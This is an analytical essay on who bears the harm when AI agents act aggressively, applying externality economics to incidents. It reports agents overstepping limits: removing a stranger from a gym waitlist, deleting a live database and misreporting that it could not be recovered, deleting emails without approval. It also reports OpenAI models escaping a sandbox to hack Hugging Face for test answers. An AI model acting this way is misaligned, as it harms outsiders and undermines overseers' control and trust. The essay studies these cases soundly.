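# Who bears the harm when AI agents act aggressively: principals or outsiders

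## The claim that buyers will prefer restrained agents

AI agents are programs that use language models to carry out tasks for people and firms, such as booking appointments, buying goods, negotiating and gathering data, often with nobody watching each step. Most of these tasks affect someone who had no say in them, such as a rival buyer or the next person in a queue, and an agent that acts too aggressively can harm those people. Some in the AI industry expect competition to solve this problem, because they think nobody wants to buy an agent that causes damage. Whether they are right depends largely on whether the damage falls on the buyer or on outsiders.

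### The Melbourne gym case

In April 2026 Andrew Bird, a Melbourne man who runs an AI document company, wanted a place in a pilates class that often filled up. He gave the task to OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to a person's apps and takes instructions over WhatsApp. According to SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a reprint of the BBC's report, he ran it on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the American company Anthropic, and had already let it manage his email and calendar and book restaurants. The story became widely known only on 10 August, through the Australian broadcaster ABC.

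The agent booked the class. It also found that the gym's system would accept reservations far beyond the permitted window, and used this to book Bird into classes months ahead. Bird was fourth on the waitlist for a class later that week, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent replied that it had cancelled the reservation of the person first in line to test what the system allowed, and that Bird was now third. A gap in the software's permission checks had let one customer's agent remove another customer. Bird told the agent to put the person back, but it could not, because the checks on adding people worked properly. The agent wrote that the stranger would "have to re-join themselves, which would put them at the back".

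According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, the fullest account of the incident, nobody appears to have told the stranger what had happened. But Bird had the agent email the maker of the booking software about the flaw, and he approved the message before it was sent.

The accounts disagree about the order of events. The Next Web, citing the ABC, reports that the agent cancelled the reservation before Bird asked about the waitlist, while SigmaLive reports that it acted in response to his question. The order matters in deciding who is to blame. Florian Roth, a security researcher, argued that Bird had asked for something the gym offered no legitimate way to do, which would make him partly responsible.

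The incident also may not have happened as told. The evidence is Bird's own record of the exchange, and Bird sells AI products. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, found considerable public scepticism for that reason. The software maker told the ABC that it does not discuss specific security matters. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber security agency, took the story seriously enough to publish advice the next day, but that advice also relies on the ABC's report. A sceptic can still use the case to examine who gains and who loses, because an agent with that access to that system would have produced the same pattern.

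### The people in the case and their roles

Bird is the principal, the person or organisation that deploys an agent and for whom it acts. He benefited overall, gaining one place on a waitlist and some bookings that the rules denied to other members. He also had an awkward evening and, months later, some press attention that he seems not to have wanted, since he declined to speak to the BBC and deleted his blog post about the episode.

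Anthropic is a provider, a company that builds or supplies the model or the agent. The OpenClaw project, which the programmer Peter Steinberger started, is the provider of the software around the model. It is hard to say what the providers lost. Anthropic did not answer the ABC's questions. Steinberger told Information Age that it was a "pretty fun" case that shows how powerful agents can be. The Next Web repeats a cynical reading from the technology site Engadget, that stories of agents overreaching quietly advertise that the technology works. A provider can also be the principal when it runs an agent for its own ends, as Anthropic was when its models got into the systems of three outside organisations during the company's own tests.

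Everyone else affected by the agent's act is an outsider. Outsiders who deal with the agent, such as suppliers, customers or rival bidders, are counterparties. The gym was a counterparty because its booking system took the agent's requests, and so was the company behind the software. The gym lost control of its booking rules, and one of its customers now had a grievance that neither the customer nor the gym knew about. The software company had a flaw to repair, although it also got a free report of it.

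The person at the head of the waitlist was a bystander, an outsider who has no dealings with the agent but is affected by it. This person lost the most and had the least chance to object. Bird gained little from that loss, since everyone further down the list moved up one place, including Bird, who was still third.

The AI Incident Database, a public register of harms involving AI, divides the parties in much the same way. Its *Andrew Bird* page lists Bird as the deployer, Anthropic and Steinberger as developers, and the removed member and the gym's other members as harmed parties. It also lists OpenClaw's other users as harmed, which is hard to justify unless the reasoning is that the episode damages their reputation.

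### What an open-ended instruction leaves room for

Bird's question about the waitlist specified a result but not how to achieve it. Most useful instructions are like this, because a person who had to spell out every step might as well do the job themselves. A careful human assistant might have called the front desk, watched for cancellations, looked for a spot in another class, and reported back that Bird was still fourth. That would be reasonable diligence, meaning the effort and means a careful human representative would use for the same instruction.

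Aggressive conduct goes beyond diligence, pursuing the principal's goal by means or on a scale that put others at risk or leave them worse off. Removing a stranger from the list is aggressive because of the means. Checking a booking page every few minutes is diligent, but sending the same harmless request thousands of times a minute is aggressive because of the scale, which may slow the site down for everybody.

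An instruction can leave out limits on how an agent may carry it out. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* surveys dozens of AI break-ins in which people set the objective and the agents improvised the means. Maarten Sap, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist interviewed in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026), attributes the problem to training. Developers train models to follow users' instructions, which can conflict with unstated expectations, such as not hacking into things. The security writer Bruce Schneier has for some time called such systems genies. In *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026), he says he used to give this sort of example in talks as a hypothetical.

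One remedy is to write the expectations down. Graham Barlow, a journalist at TechRadar, now ends every instruction to an agent with a line telling it to use only the options open to an ordinary user and to take no irreversible step without asking. This probably helps, but the principal has to think of it. Engadget's writer reasonably asked whether Bird was supposed to specify "without any hacking" when requesting a gym class.

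The claim also assumes that the principal wants restraint. The Australian Signals Directorate classifies the case as "specification gaming", its term for shortcuts that technically achieve an objective but conflict with the user's intention. That fits Bird, who wanted the removal undone, but it would not fit a principal who was delighted to be third and did not care how it happened. For that principal, the agent would have done its job well, even though the stranger would still have been removed from the list.

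### The market argument and its premise

Buyers may prefer restrained agents because a reckless agent is likely to damage something of its principal's before it damages anything else. A useful agent has to be trusted with its principal's email, files, accounts and reputation. OpenClaw and other agents have already made headlines for deleting important data, according to Information Age. Principals cannot check every step, since not having to check is much of what they are paying for, so they have to choose an agent by its general habits. Those habits may well carry over from one setting to another. An agent that ignores a limit on a gym's server might also ignore one on its principal's, so even a buyer who cares nothing for strangers has a reason to avoid it.

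Buyers can also switch suppliers. *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025) reports that Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, used only OpenAI's models in its Copilot office software until it found Claude better with spreadsheets and presentations, and switched. A company that will change suppliers over spreadsheets will surely do so over an agent that corrupts its records or offends its customers. Suppliers notice when buyers leave for this reason and train their next models to be more restrained.

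Some of this shift toward restrained agents has happened. Steinberger says the latest models from the leading companies will usually refuse to do the kind of thing Bird's agent did. The startup Arcade raised $60 million in June 2026 for software that sits outside an agent and checks each request against what the user is allowed to do. But agents still take unauthorised actions. Britain's AI Security Institute counted 19 across 122 test runs, according to The Next Web.

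Anthropic's founders make this argument. "Businesses value trust and reliability," its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Kahn. His sister Daniela, the company's president, is quoted in Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* as saying, "No one says 'we want a less safe product.'" Their best evidence comes from a customer, the software company Salesforce. Salesforce's Nick Johnston told Kahn that its clients, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it towards Anthropic because they felt Anthropic's model was more secure. Figures that the companies gave investors in the summer of 2025 put revenue from selling developers access to their models at $3.1 billion for Anthropic and $2.9 billion for OpenAI. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) still credited Anthropic's safety-first positioning with reassuring corporate buyers.

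The revenue figures are weak evidence that buyers prefer restrained agents. Kahn attributes Claude's success largely to its being better at work that businesses care about, above all writing code, and warns that cheaper rivals could undercut it. A company that buys the best coding model and gets caution along with it has not shown that it would pay for caution. Dario Amodei's comments also suggest that the market does not reward every precaution. In an interview that Fortune (2026) reported in February, he spoke of "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and said that Anthropic's safety work made things harder still.

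Johnston's evidence is better because it gives the buyers' motive, but those buyers fear behavior that would hurt them. In Kahn's examples, customers think Claude is less likely to explain how to make a bioweapon, reveal company secrets or spew hate speech. If a bank's agent did any of these, the bank would face a loss or a scandal. None of the examples resembles the case of a stranger who loses a place on a waitlist and never learns why.

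The market argument assumes that the buyer feels the damage, though its supporters seldom say so. The argument is strong when an agent deletes its principal's files, because the principal does feel that damage. In the gym case, the assumption held only weakly. Bird told the ABC that it was "not the end of the world" and that he had not been hard on himself, although he also called the episode a warning to use the agent responsibly. So he had a conscience about it, which does matter to some principals. But his conscience could affect him only because the agent had told him what it did. If the agent had told him only that he was now third, he would have been a satisfied user.

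It is unclear whether the law would have held him liable. Hayden Delaney, an Australian technology lawyer, said the user, the agent's designer, the model's developer or even the operator of the faulty system could be liable, and called the area unknown.

The opposite claim is that buyers will choose ruthless agents, and companies will build them, as long as other people bear the harm. An agent that grabs a place or pressures a supplier gets more for its principal than a polite one does.

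Both are selection arguments, claims that competition among agents and their buyers will make one kind of agent more common, and they disagree about where the damage lands. The answer need not be the same for everything an agent does. Four kinds of harm to outsiders need judging separately:

- **Unsolicited messages** use up the time of people who never asked for them. Willison (2026) recalls how AI Village, a public experiment with agents, spammed prominent open-source developers with "acts of kindness".
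- **Exploitation of counterparties** covers deception and bargaining that preys on the other side's weakness. In one case that Tuquero mentions, an agent invented identities to try to trick people into installing malicious code.
- **Taking of scarce capacity** is what happened at the gym, and it does not require a security flaw. The Globe and Mail tried using a bot to get high-demand bookings and found it remarkably easy, as Isaacs (2026), in *The AI in the line*, relates.
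- **Damage to shared systems** falls on services that many people use and no single user fully pays for, such as a public wiki or a package registry, the kind of library from which programmers download each other's code.

External harm is the part of the harm that first falls on outsiders. For each of the four, the returned share is the fraction of the external harm that the principal can expect to pay for eventually, through the law, lost business or other costs.

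## Working out how much of the harm comes back to the principal

Nobody publishes returned shares, so anyone who wants one for a particular kind of conduct has to estimate it. The procedure is to fix a baseline, list everyone the conduct affects, separate transfers (losses to one party that are equal gains to another) from real losses, and then estimate the share. The estimate comes last because a share means little until the total harm is defined.

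### Why the harm can stay with outsiders

In *The Economics of Welfare*, the English economist Arthur Pigou described a person whose paid work for a customer also helps or harms other people. The worker cannot charge the people who benefit, and the people who suffer cannot make the worker compensate them. Economists now call such a side effect an externality. Pigou's examples include a landowner whose game-keeping lets rabbits overrun the neighbor's land, motorists who wear out the roads, and factory smoke. In each case, the person deciding weighs only the harm that reaches them, so they do more of the harmful activity than they would if they bore all of it.

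In the smoke example, investigators in 1918 compared the cost of household washing in smoky Manchester with the cost in clean Harrogate. The difference was 7½ old pence a week (about a thirtieth of a pound) for each working-class household, and more than £290,000 a year across the whole city. No household would have gone to court over 7½ pence a week, so the chimney owners could ignore the total.

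Pigou concluded that two parties to a contract cannot remove this kind of harm by changing their terms, because it falls on somebody outside the contract. He therefore looked to the state to tax or restrain the harmful activity. His reasoning applies directly to the market argument, since the stranger on the gym's waitlist has no part in the negotiation between an agent's buyer and seller, however well those two understand each other.

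The economist Ronald Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, replied that the injured person can offer a deal. In his example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's land, where a third steer would destroy another $3 of crops. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, keeping the third steer costs him $3. If it does not, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of the steer, which he gives up if he keeps it. Either way, he keeps the steer only if it is worth more to him than the crops it ruins. The law affects how much money each man ends up with, but not how many cattle the rancher keeps.

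Coase also argued that preventing this kind of harm to one party harms the other. Protecting crops from straying cattle means producing less meat, and restraining an agent likewise deprives its principal of some benefit, so the sensible aim is to avoid the larger loss.

All this assumes that making a deal costs nothing, which Coase himself called very unrealistic. The parties have to find each other, explain what they want, negotiate, write down the agreement and check that everyone keeps to it. Two neighbors can manage that by talking. The person at the head of the gym's waitlist would have had to learn that an agent was about to remove them, find out whose it was, and reach Andrew Bird before it acted. When thousands of strangers each stand to lose a few dollars, each would spend more than that on negotiating, and would do better by letting the others pay.

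AI agents may make bargaining cheaper. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out in *The Coasean Singularity?* that agents could do work such as negotiating terms, writing contracts and monitoring compliance at very low cost. That would let people settle more kinds of disputes by making a deal. But a victim would still need to know whom to negotiate with, and would still be tempted to let others pay. Coase also conceded that a rancher might enlarge his herd just to extract a bigger payment, although he thought this would not change the eventual outcome. Threats of that kind would cost almost nothing to make with software.

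### Fixing the baseline

The baseline is what an agent using reasonable diligence would have done with the same instruction, and the estimate should include only differences from it. Coase's example of a rancher shows why. Three steers destroy $6 of crops in total, but the relevant damage when deciding whether to add the third is the $3 it adds.

Suppose an online retailer has an agent watch the prices of 300 small shops that sell the same goods. A careful employee would check each shop's site a few times a day. The agent checks every few seconds, which lets the retailer respond to price changes sooner but raises the shops' hosting bills. The gain to count is only the extra profit from these more frequent checks, because the profit from watching prices at all is part of the baseline.

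There is often evidence for the baseline, such as what staff did before the firm had an agent, how ordinary customers use the site, or what limits the site publishes. People can still disagree about it. A shop might say that no automated checking is acceptable, and the retailer might answer that a shop that blocks its agent is the one doing harm. Arithmetic alone will not settle this because, as Coase pointed out, harm runs both ways. When two baselines are defensible, it is best to run the estimate with each and see whether the answer changes.

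### Listing who gains and who loses

The list of affected parties should include the principal, the provider, the counterparties, the bystanders and anyone who gains. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give an example that shows how quickly the list grows. A manufacturer's purchasing agent reads a supplier's web page containing hidden instructions to treat a rival supplier as out of stock. The agent obeys and pays 20% above the market price. The manufacturer loses money, the dishonest supplier gains some, and the rival loses sales without knowing it was competing for them. If the goods matter for safety, the manufacturer's workers may also bear a risk.

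In the same example, the agent places forty such orders before anyone reviews them. A clerk who misread the page would probably have placed only one. Estimates of the harm from agents therefore need to cover a period, such as a month, because the harm from a single act may look trivial, but the agent may repeat the act until somebody stops it.

### Separating transfers from real losses

Suppose the retailer uses what its agent learns to undercut the 300 shops, and their profits fall by $2,000 a month. Economists would not count that loss as harm. Pigou explained why in a discussion of new machinery. When a better method lowers the price of a product, the older producers lose exactly what their customers gain. Sales move to the newcomer because it can supply the goods for less than the old producer would have to spend to keep making them, and buyers receive the difference. Pigou used the argument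 against towns that held back electric lighting to protect their gas works, and against the canal interests that had opposed the early railways. He added that if newcomers were held responsible for their rivals' lost earnings, improvements of every kind would arrive later.

Effects that work only through prices are called pecuniary externalities. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, expect agents to produce many of them. Agents that search more easily than people do could intensify competition among sellers and lower prices. This would make sellers worse off and buyers better off without destroying anything.

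The hosting bills, by contrast, are a real loss. They cover machines and electricity that served no customer, and no one else is richer for it.

Many cases involve both a transfer and a real loss. When Bird's agent removed the person at the head of the waitlist, everyone behind moved up, so the lost place was mostly a transfer. The real loss was the stranger's wasted plans, the trouble of rejoining, and the chance that the place in the class went to someone who wanted it less. Pigou saw a similar mixture in hard bargaining and deception. The money that changes hands is a transfer, but the effort spent winning it produces nothing for the community, and two rivals who spend equally to take customers from each other may end up where they began. Deception usually does further damage by leading people to make and buy things they would not otherwise have wanted.

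A transfer that an agent obtains by deceit counts as external harm when estimating what comes back to the principal, because the person who lost the money may well want it back. The transfer is excluded only when calculating whether everyone taken together is worse off, because the recipient's gain offsets the loss. Losses from ordinary price competition are excluded from both calculations, since a seller who was merely undercut usually has nothing to claim.

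### The test

Aggression pays the principal when

extra gain > extra own loss + (returned share × external harm).

Every term is a difference from the baseline. The extra own loss is whatever the aggression costs the principal directly, before any outsider responds.

In the retailer's case, assume that constant checking earns the retailer $400 more a month than diligent checking but adds $100 to its own expected losses, mainly from the cost of running the agent so often and the risk of mistakes. Assume also that it costs each of the 300 shops $5 a month in hosting, for a total of $1,500. The retailer is then $300 ahead before any of the harm comes back to it. Restraint is better for the retailer only if more than $300 of the $1,500, or 20%, comes back.

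The net loss to everyone is at least $1,200 a month. If bargaining took no time or money, the shops could offer the retailer any sum between $300 and $1,500 a month to slow its agent down, and both sides would gain. The cheapest such deal, split equally, would cost each shop $1 a month and leave it $4 better off, which is too little for any shopkeeper to organize the other 299.

### Breaking the returned share into four factors

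The share of the harm that comes back to the principal is hard to guess directly. It is easier to estimate by multiplying four proportions: the share of the harm that outsiders notice, the share of noticed harm that they trace to the principal, the share of traced harm that they pursue, and the share of pursued harm that they recover.

The sequence resembles one that sociologists of law have long used. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) divides the development of a dispute into naming, blaming and claiming: people realize that something has injured them, hold somebody responsible, and ask that person for a remedy. Only a small fraction of injuries reach the claiming stage, and most drop out early.

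People have to notice a harm before they can seek compensation for it. Shipyard workers who installed insulation took it for granted that they would be short of breath after ten years. According to Felstiner and colleagues, asbestosis became a basis for compensation only when the workers stopped accepting this as normal. Kritzer calls this first obstacle to a lawsuit the "recognition barrier". Harm from AI agents can be just as easy to miss. A shopkeeper who sees a hosting bill rise by $5 will probably put it down to a busy month.

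A victim who notices the harm may not know who caused it. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who Owns This Agent?* that the evidence is split between the affected site's operator, who can see the traffic but not the account behind the agent, and the company that hosts the model, which has records tied to the account but cannot see what the agent did to the site. When an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test in 2026, Hugging Face detected and contained the attack. It learned where the attack had come from only when its investigation converged with OpenAI's.

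Chocron and colleagues accept that investigators can solve single cases like this one by combining records from several organizations, but they worry about the number of cases. They propose that an authorized body plant a distinctive code in material the agent will read, then ask the model's host to search its records for that code within a short period. This should work for careless principals, and the researchers have developed a version for those who try to hide. It cannot reach a principal who runs the model on private machines.

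Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, call the link between an agent's act and a human principal "thin identity", and regard it as a precondition for holding the right person liable. They expect this link to become harder to establish as agents hand work to other agents. Tracing can be easy when an agent books or buys through its principal's own account, because at least the business it deals with has the principal's name.

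People can **pursue** a loss by suing, demanding a refund, complaining to a regulator or taking their business elsewhere. Felstiner and colleagues observe that many people with a grievance tell their friends and never approach whoever caused it. The size of the loss matters, since writing to the retailer about a $5 loss would take more than $5 worth of a shopkeeper's time. Legal limits on who may sue, and for what kind of loss, make pursuit even less likely.

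**Recovered.** Even a determined victim may get back less than the full loss. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, argues that lawsuits are a weak control on risk when the party at fault may never be sued or may be unable to pay in full. An individual with few assets may well be unable to pay in full for harm done by an agent that can reach thousands of people. The principal can also lose more than the victim did, as when a valuable customer leaves over a small injury, which makes this factor greater than one.

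### The same harm with many victims and with one

The retailer's case has two versions. In the first, each of the 300 shops bears its own $5 cost. In the second, all the shops use one hosting platform that charges a flat fee, so the platform bears the whole $1,500. The platform has engineers who monitor its traffic and lawyers who send legal letters. The factors below are assumptions chosen to be plausible.

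| | 300 small shops | One platform |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | 0.5 | 1 |
| Traced | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Pursued | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Recovered | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Returned share | 2% | 57.6% |
| Cost returned to the retailer | $30 | $864 |
| Aggression compared with restraint | $270 ahead | $564 behind |

The agent's actions and the total harm are the same in both versions, but a retailer that cares only about money would choose the aggressive agent in one and the restrained agent in the other.

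The concentration of harm can therefore matter more than its size. At a returned share of 2%, the harm to the small shops would have to grow tenfold, to $15,000 a month, for the retailer to break even. At 57.6%, about $521 of harm to the platform would be enough. Real cases often fall in between, and then the returned share has to be worked out separately for each group of victims. If the platform hosted only 100 of the shops, it would bear $500 of harm and return $288 of it to the retailer, while the other 200 shops would bear $1,000 and return $20. The total of $308 would leave the retailer $8 worse off than without aggression, so one alert victim bearing a third of the harm would be just about enough to protect the others.

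Because the factors are multiplied together, improving just one may achieve little. In the version with small shops, raising any single factor to 100% would return no more than 10% of the harm to the principal. Perfect tracing alone would return 5%. If the shops traced all the harm they noticed and pursued all the harm they traced, the share would reach 25% and restraint would be the principal's better option, but that is a lot to expect over $5. A court could in principle make up for a low share by awarding more than the loss, if somebody brings the case.

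Darapaneni and colleagues reach a similar result for fines under India's data protection law. In their illustration, compliance costs a firm 100 million rupees a year, while a firm that is caught pays a fine of 2.5 billion and loses another billion from damage to its reputation. The firm should comply if the chance of a penalized breach is above about 3%. They conclude that the regulator's ability to detect violations matters more than the size of the fine, which is already large. A fine has an advantage over compensation here because it can be large even when each victim's loss is small.

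### How estimates go wrong

A wrong baseline can reverse the answer. Suppose diligent checking would have earned the retailer $600 a month at almost no cost to the shops, so the aggressive agent earns $1,000 more than no agent would. Someone who uses "no agent" as the baseline will credit aggression with the full $1,000. Aggression then appears to leave the retailer $36 ahead even when the platform is the victim, although the retailer would do much better with a diligent agent.

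Counting transfers as losses makes the market look more protective than it is. The shops cannot recover the $2,000 in profits they lost to a cheaper competitor. Adding that sum to the external harm raises the total to $3,500 and lowers the share that must come back to the retailer to justify restraint from 20% to under 9%. An analyst who believed that 10% of the harm came back would then wrongly conclude that the retailer had reason to restrain its agent. At 10%, only $150 of the $1,500 in hosting costs would come back, half of what restraint requires.

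Unnoticed harm is easy to record as zero, especially for someone working from complaints. In the small shops example, the first three factors reduce $1,500 of harm to $60 of claims, and the retailer pays half of that. Its complaints file would show a minor problem, half of it already put right, when the true returned share is 2%. Unnoticed harm lowers the returned share, but it remains part of the external harm. Felstiner and colleagues suggest a way around this in a different setting, where researchers looking for house buyers with unfair loans could read the loan documents instead of asking the buyers. Researchers studying agents could similarly work from server and booking records.

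The remaining mistake is to count a cost to principals as a group as a cost to the one who caused it. Suppose the shops respond by installing tools that slow down every automated visitor, and that this costs each of 1,000 retailers with agents $1.50 a month. Together they lose $1,500 a month, but the retailer that caused the problem loses only $1.50 of that. Even if the tools would disappear once this retailer slowed its agent down, doing so would save it $1.50 a month and cost it $270. This is an example of the problem Shahidi and colleagues warn about, in which externalities mean that adopting agents can be rational for each user and still turn out badly for everyone.

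## Losses that reach the principal without a court

When an agent destroys its principal's own property, the principal bears the loss without any lawsuit. Harm to outsiders can also lead to losses for the principal without a court, through bad publicity, lost customers, the cost of investigating what happened, and regulators' inquiries. How much of the outsiders' loss the principal ends up bearing in these ways depends heavily on who the victim and the principal are.

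### Agents that damage their own principals

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for people who sell business software, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then told him that he could not get the data back, but he restored it himself. Lemkin wrote on X that he had also run up more than $600 in extra charges in three and a half days, on a plan that cost $25 a month.

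Lemkin bore the harm, which was mostly lost time and a bad scare. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion unacceptable and promised Lemkin a refund. Over that weekend Replit began separating the databases customers use for development from those that hold live data. Masad also promised a mode in which the agent could plan and discuss changes but not make them.

Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, had a similar experience with her email in February 2026. She had tried OpenClaw on a small test inbox for weeks and come to trust it. When she gave it her real inbox, she told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval. The real inbox was so large that the program had to compress its record of the conversation, and her instruction was lost in the process. It started deleting messages, and when she could not stop it from her phone, she ran to her computer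 to shut it down. On X, Yue called this a beginner's mistake on her part.

At Amazon, the damage reached customers too. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 to a service that shows cloud customers their spending. Employees told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent make changes and it decided to delete and rebuild its working environment. Amazon disputed this account, blaming an employee whose access was too broad, and said that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. But it began requiring a second person's review before anyone could get access to live systems.

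These are the best cases for the market argument. The principal noticed the damage almost at once, knew which agent had caused it, and could change the arrangement the same day. Replit also responded quickly, but Lemkin had a large following, and a little-known customer might have waited longer.

There is much less evidence that such events change what people buy. In September 2025, two months after the deletion, Replit announced that its annualized revenue had grown from $2.8 million to $150 million in less than a year. Replit could have grown that fast even if the deletion drove away many existing and potential customers. Still, Lemkin kept building with Replit, and Amazon kept using Kiro.

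Permissions did change, and this matters for outsiders. A principal who has lost a database can buy a more careful agent, or can keep the same agent and restrict its access to the database. Restricting access is usually quicker and cheaper, but it protects only the principal, whereas a more careful agent might also take care with other people's property. Separate databases and a second reviewer would not have helped the stranger whom Andrew Bird's agent removed from the gym's waitlist.

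### What happened at Hugging Face

The most expensive known case of harm to outsiders began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had deliberately switched off the filters that normally stop them. Nobody had told the models to attack another company, but they got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently because they reasoned that it might be storing the test answers.

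Hugging Face was an unusually capable victim. It detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. It also reported the break-in to the FBI and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it, and OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that the model was its own.

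OpenAI was both the provider and the principal, so it had no one to share the blame with, whereas Bird could share it with Anthropic and the makers of OpenClaw. This probably made OpenAI's losses greater than an ordinary principal's would have been.

OpenAI also gained nothing from the break-in itself, because a model that steals the answers ruins the test. It gained only what it had saved on precautions. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training and test run in which models used tools. No sensible company would have chosen to attack Hugging Face, but one could easily choose to save money on monitoring, so the decision that the costs could influence was how closely to watch and confine the agents.

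### What it cost OpenAI

Finding out what the agents had done was expensive. Two OpenAI employees told the Black Hat security conference in August that the company had used 3 million GPU hours on the investigation (a GPU hour is one hour of work by a specialized chip that runs AI models). They had set other AI systems to read more than 7 billion log entries. Three infrastructure experts estimated that this computing was worth between $4 million and $15 million, depending on the chips, and Forlini thought $7 million was a safe guess (Forlini, 2026, *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*).

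Forlini adds that OpenAI may have taken the computing time from its existing research budget instead of buying more. That would have lowered the cash cost but left less computing time for research, which is also a loss to OpenAI. One of its engineers said at the conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security."

The slowdown may well have cost more than the investigation. Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, and it let each kind of work resume only after checking it. On 18 August it said that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It had paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest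 planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

The new monitoring is a continuing expense. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers, though this varies a lot with the kind of work. At that rate, monitoring $35 million of computing would cost $7 million, which is Forlini's figure for the whole investigation.

The Hugging Face incident caused only part of this loss. OpenAI said it also slowed down because of early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be dangerously good at hacking. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), although it also said the incident had underscored the urgency. A company preparing to sell shares to the public has a reason to present expensive repairs as foresight,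 but Astra's abilities would have required some of this work even if no agent had escaped.

The $7 million total also overstates what OpenAI lost by harming outsiders, because the models had moved through its own research network before they reached the internet. A company that finds agents loose in its own network would investigate even if they had never reached anyone else's. Part of the total is therefore the cost of the incident in OpenAI's own network, and no published figure separates that part from the rest.

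### Regulators and investors

On 3 August, within two weeks of OpenAI's admission, the attorneys general of fifteen states sent a letter telling the company to preserve its records of the incident and of any earlier ones (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They also asked it to stop this kind of hacking test until it could show that it had them under control. They wrote that OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws.

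Alabama went further on 24 August, when its attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced an investigation of OpenAI under the state's consumer-protection laws (Reuters, *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). His office also subpoenaed the company (Gold, *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). California opened its own investigation in September and issued a subpoena around the start of October. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* also mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to step up an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

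In October, the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the break-ins at both companies and about whether any of the victims were based in the EU. Stanciuc (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said that so far it had only asked questions and was assessing the replies.

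None of these inquiries is known to have led to a fine. OpenAI still has to spend money on lawyers and staff time, and the inquiries could lead to a much larger loss. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. For a company that sells $10 billion a year, the maximum would be $300 million, and a 2% chance of paying it would have an expected cost of $6 million, close to Forlini's figure for the investigation. The real chance may be lower, because the Act exempts research and OpenAI's models escaped during a test. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk, but Stanciuc reports that legal experts have questioned whether the law applies that broadly.

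Investors could impose the largest cost. Forlini expects OpenAI's handling of the affair to affect its IPO price. For a company worth $500 billion, a 0.1% lower price would reduce its value by $500 million, many times the cost of the investigation. But nobody has measured this effect, and it may be small. The incident was also a frightening demonstration of how capable OpenAI's models are, which some investors may like.

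### What Hugging Face got

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the full records of what the agents had done, so that researchers could study them. He also asked for $100 million worth of computing power to help Hugging Face's users build defenses against cyberattacks. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026).

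Four days later Delangue told CNN that the two companies were having "good conversations". Asked whether he would sue if OpenAI refused, he said he did not want to, and that a startup of about 200 people did not necessarily have the legal resources or the will. Novak (2026) wrote in *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million* that it was unclear whether OpenAI would ever provide the computing power. Neither company appears to have announced a payment since.

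In September a New York non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, did sue, asking a California court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computer systems without permission. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the non-profit is not seeking damages and that Hugging Face is not a party, so even a complete victory would bring Hugging Face no money. OpenAI says the case has no merit.

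As far as is publicly known, OpenAI spent millions of dollars because of the incident and Hugging Face received none of it. Money spent on an investigation discourages carelessness by OpenAI as much as the same amount paid to the victim. But the lack of compensation matters a great deal to Hugging Face, which had to repair its own systems and pay for its own investigation.

Hugging Face has not published what the attack cost it, so nobody can calculate the returned share. Suppose the attack cost it $2 million, and $5 million of OpenAI's investigation costs were due to the harm to outsiders. OpenAI would then have paid 250% of the external harm, not counting any delay to its research. The share can be that high because these costs depend on how alarming an incident is and how hard it is to untangle, which have little to do with the size of the victim's loss.

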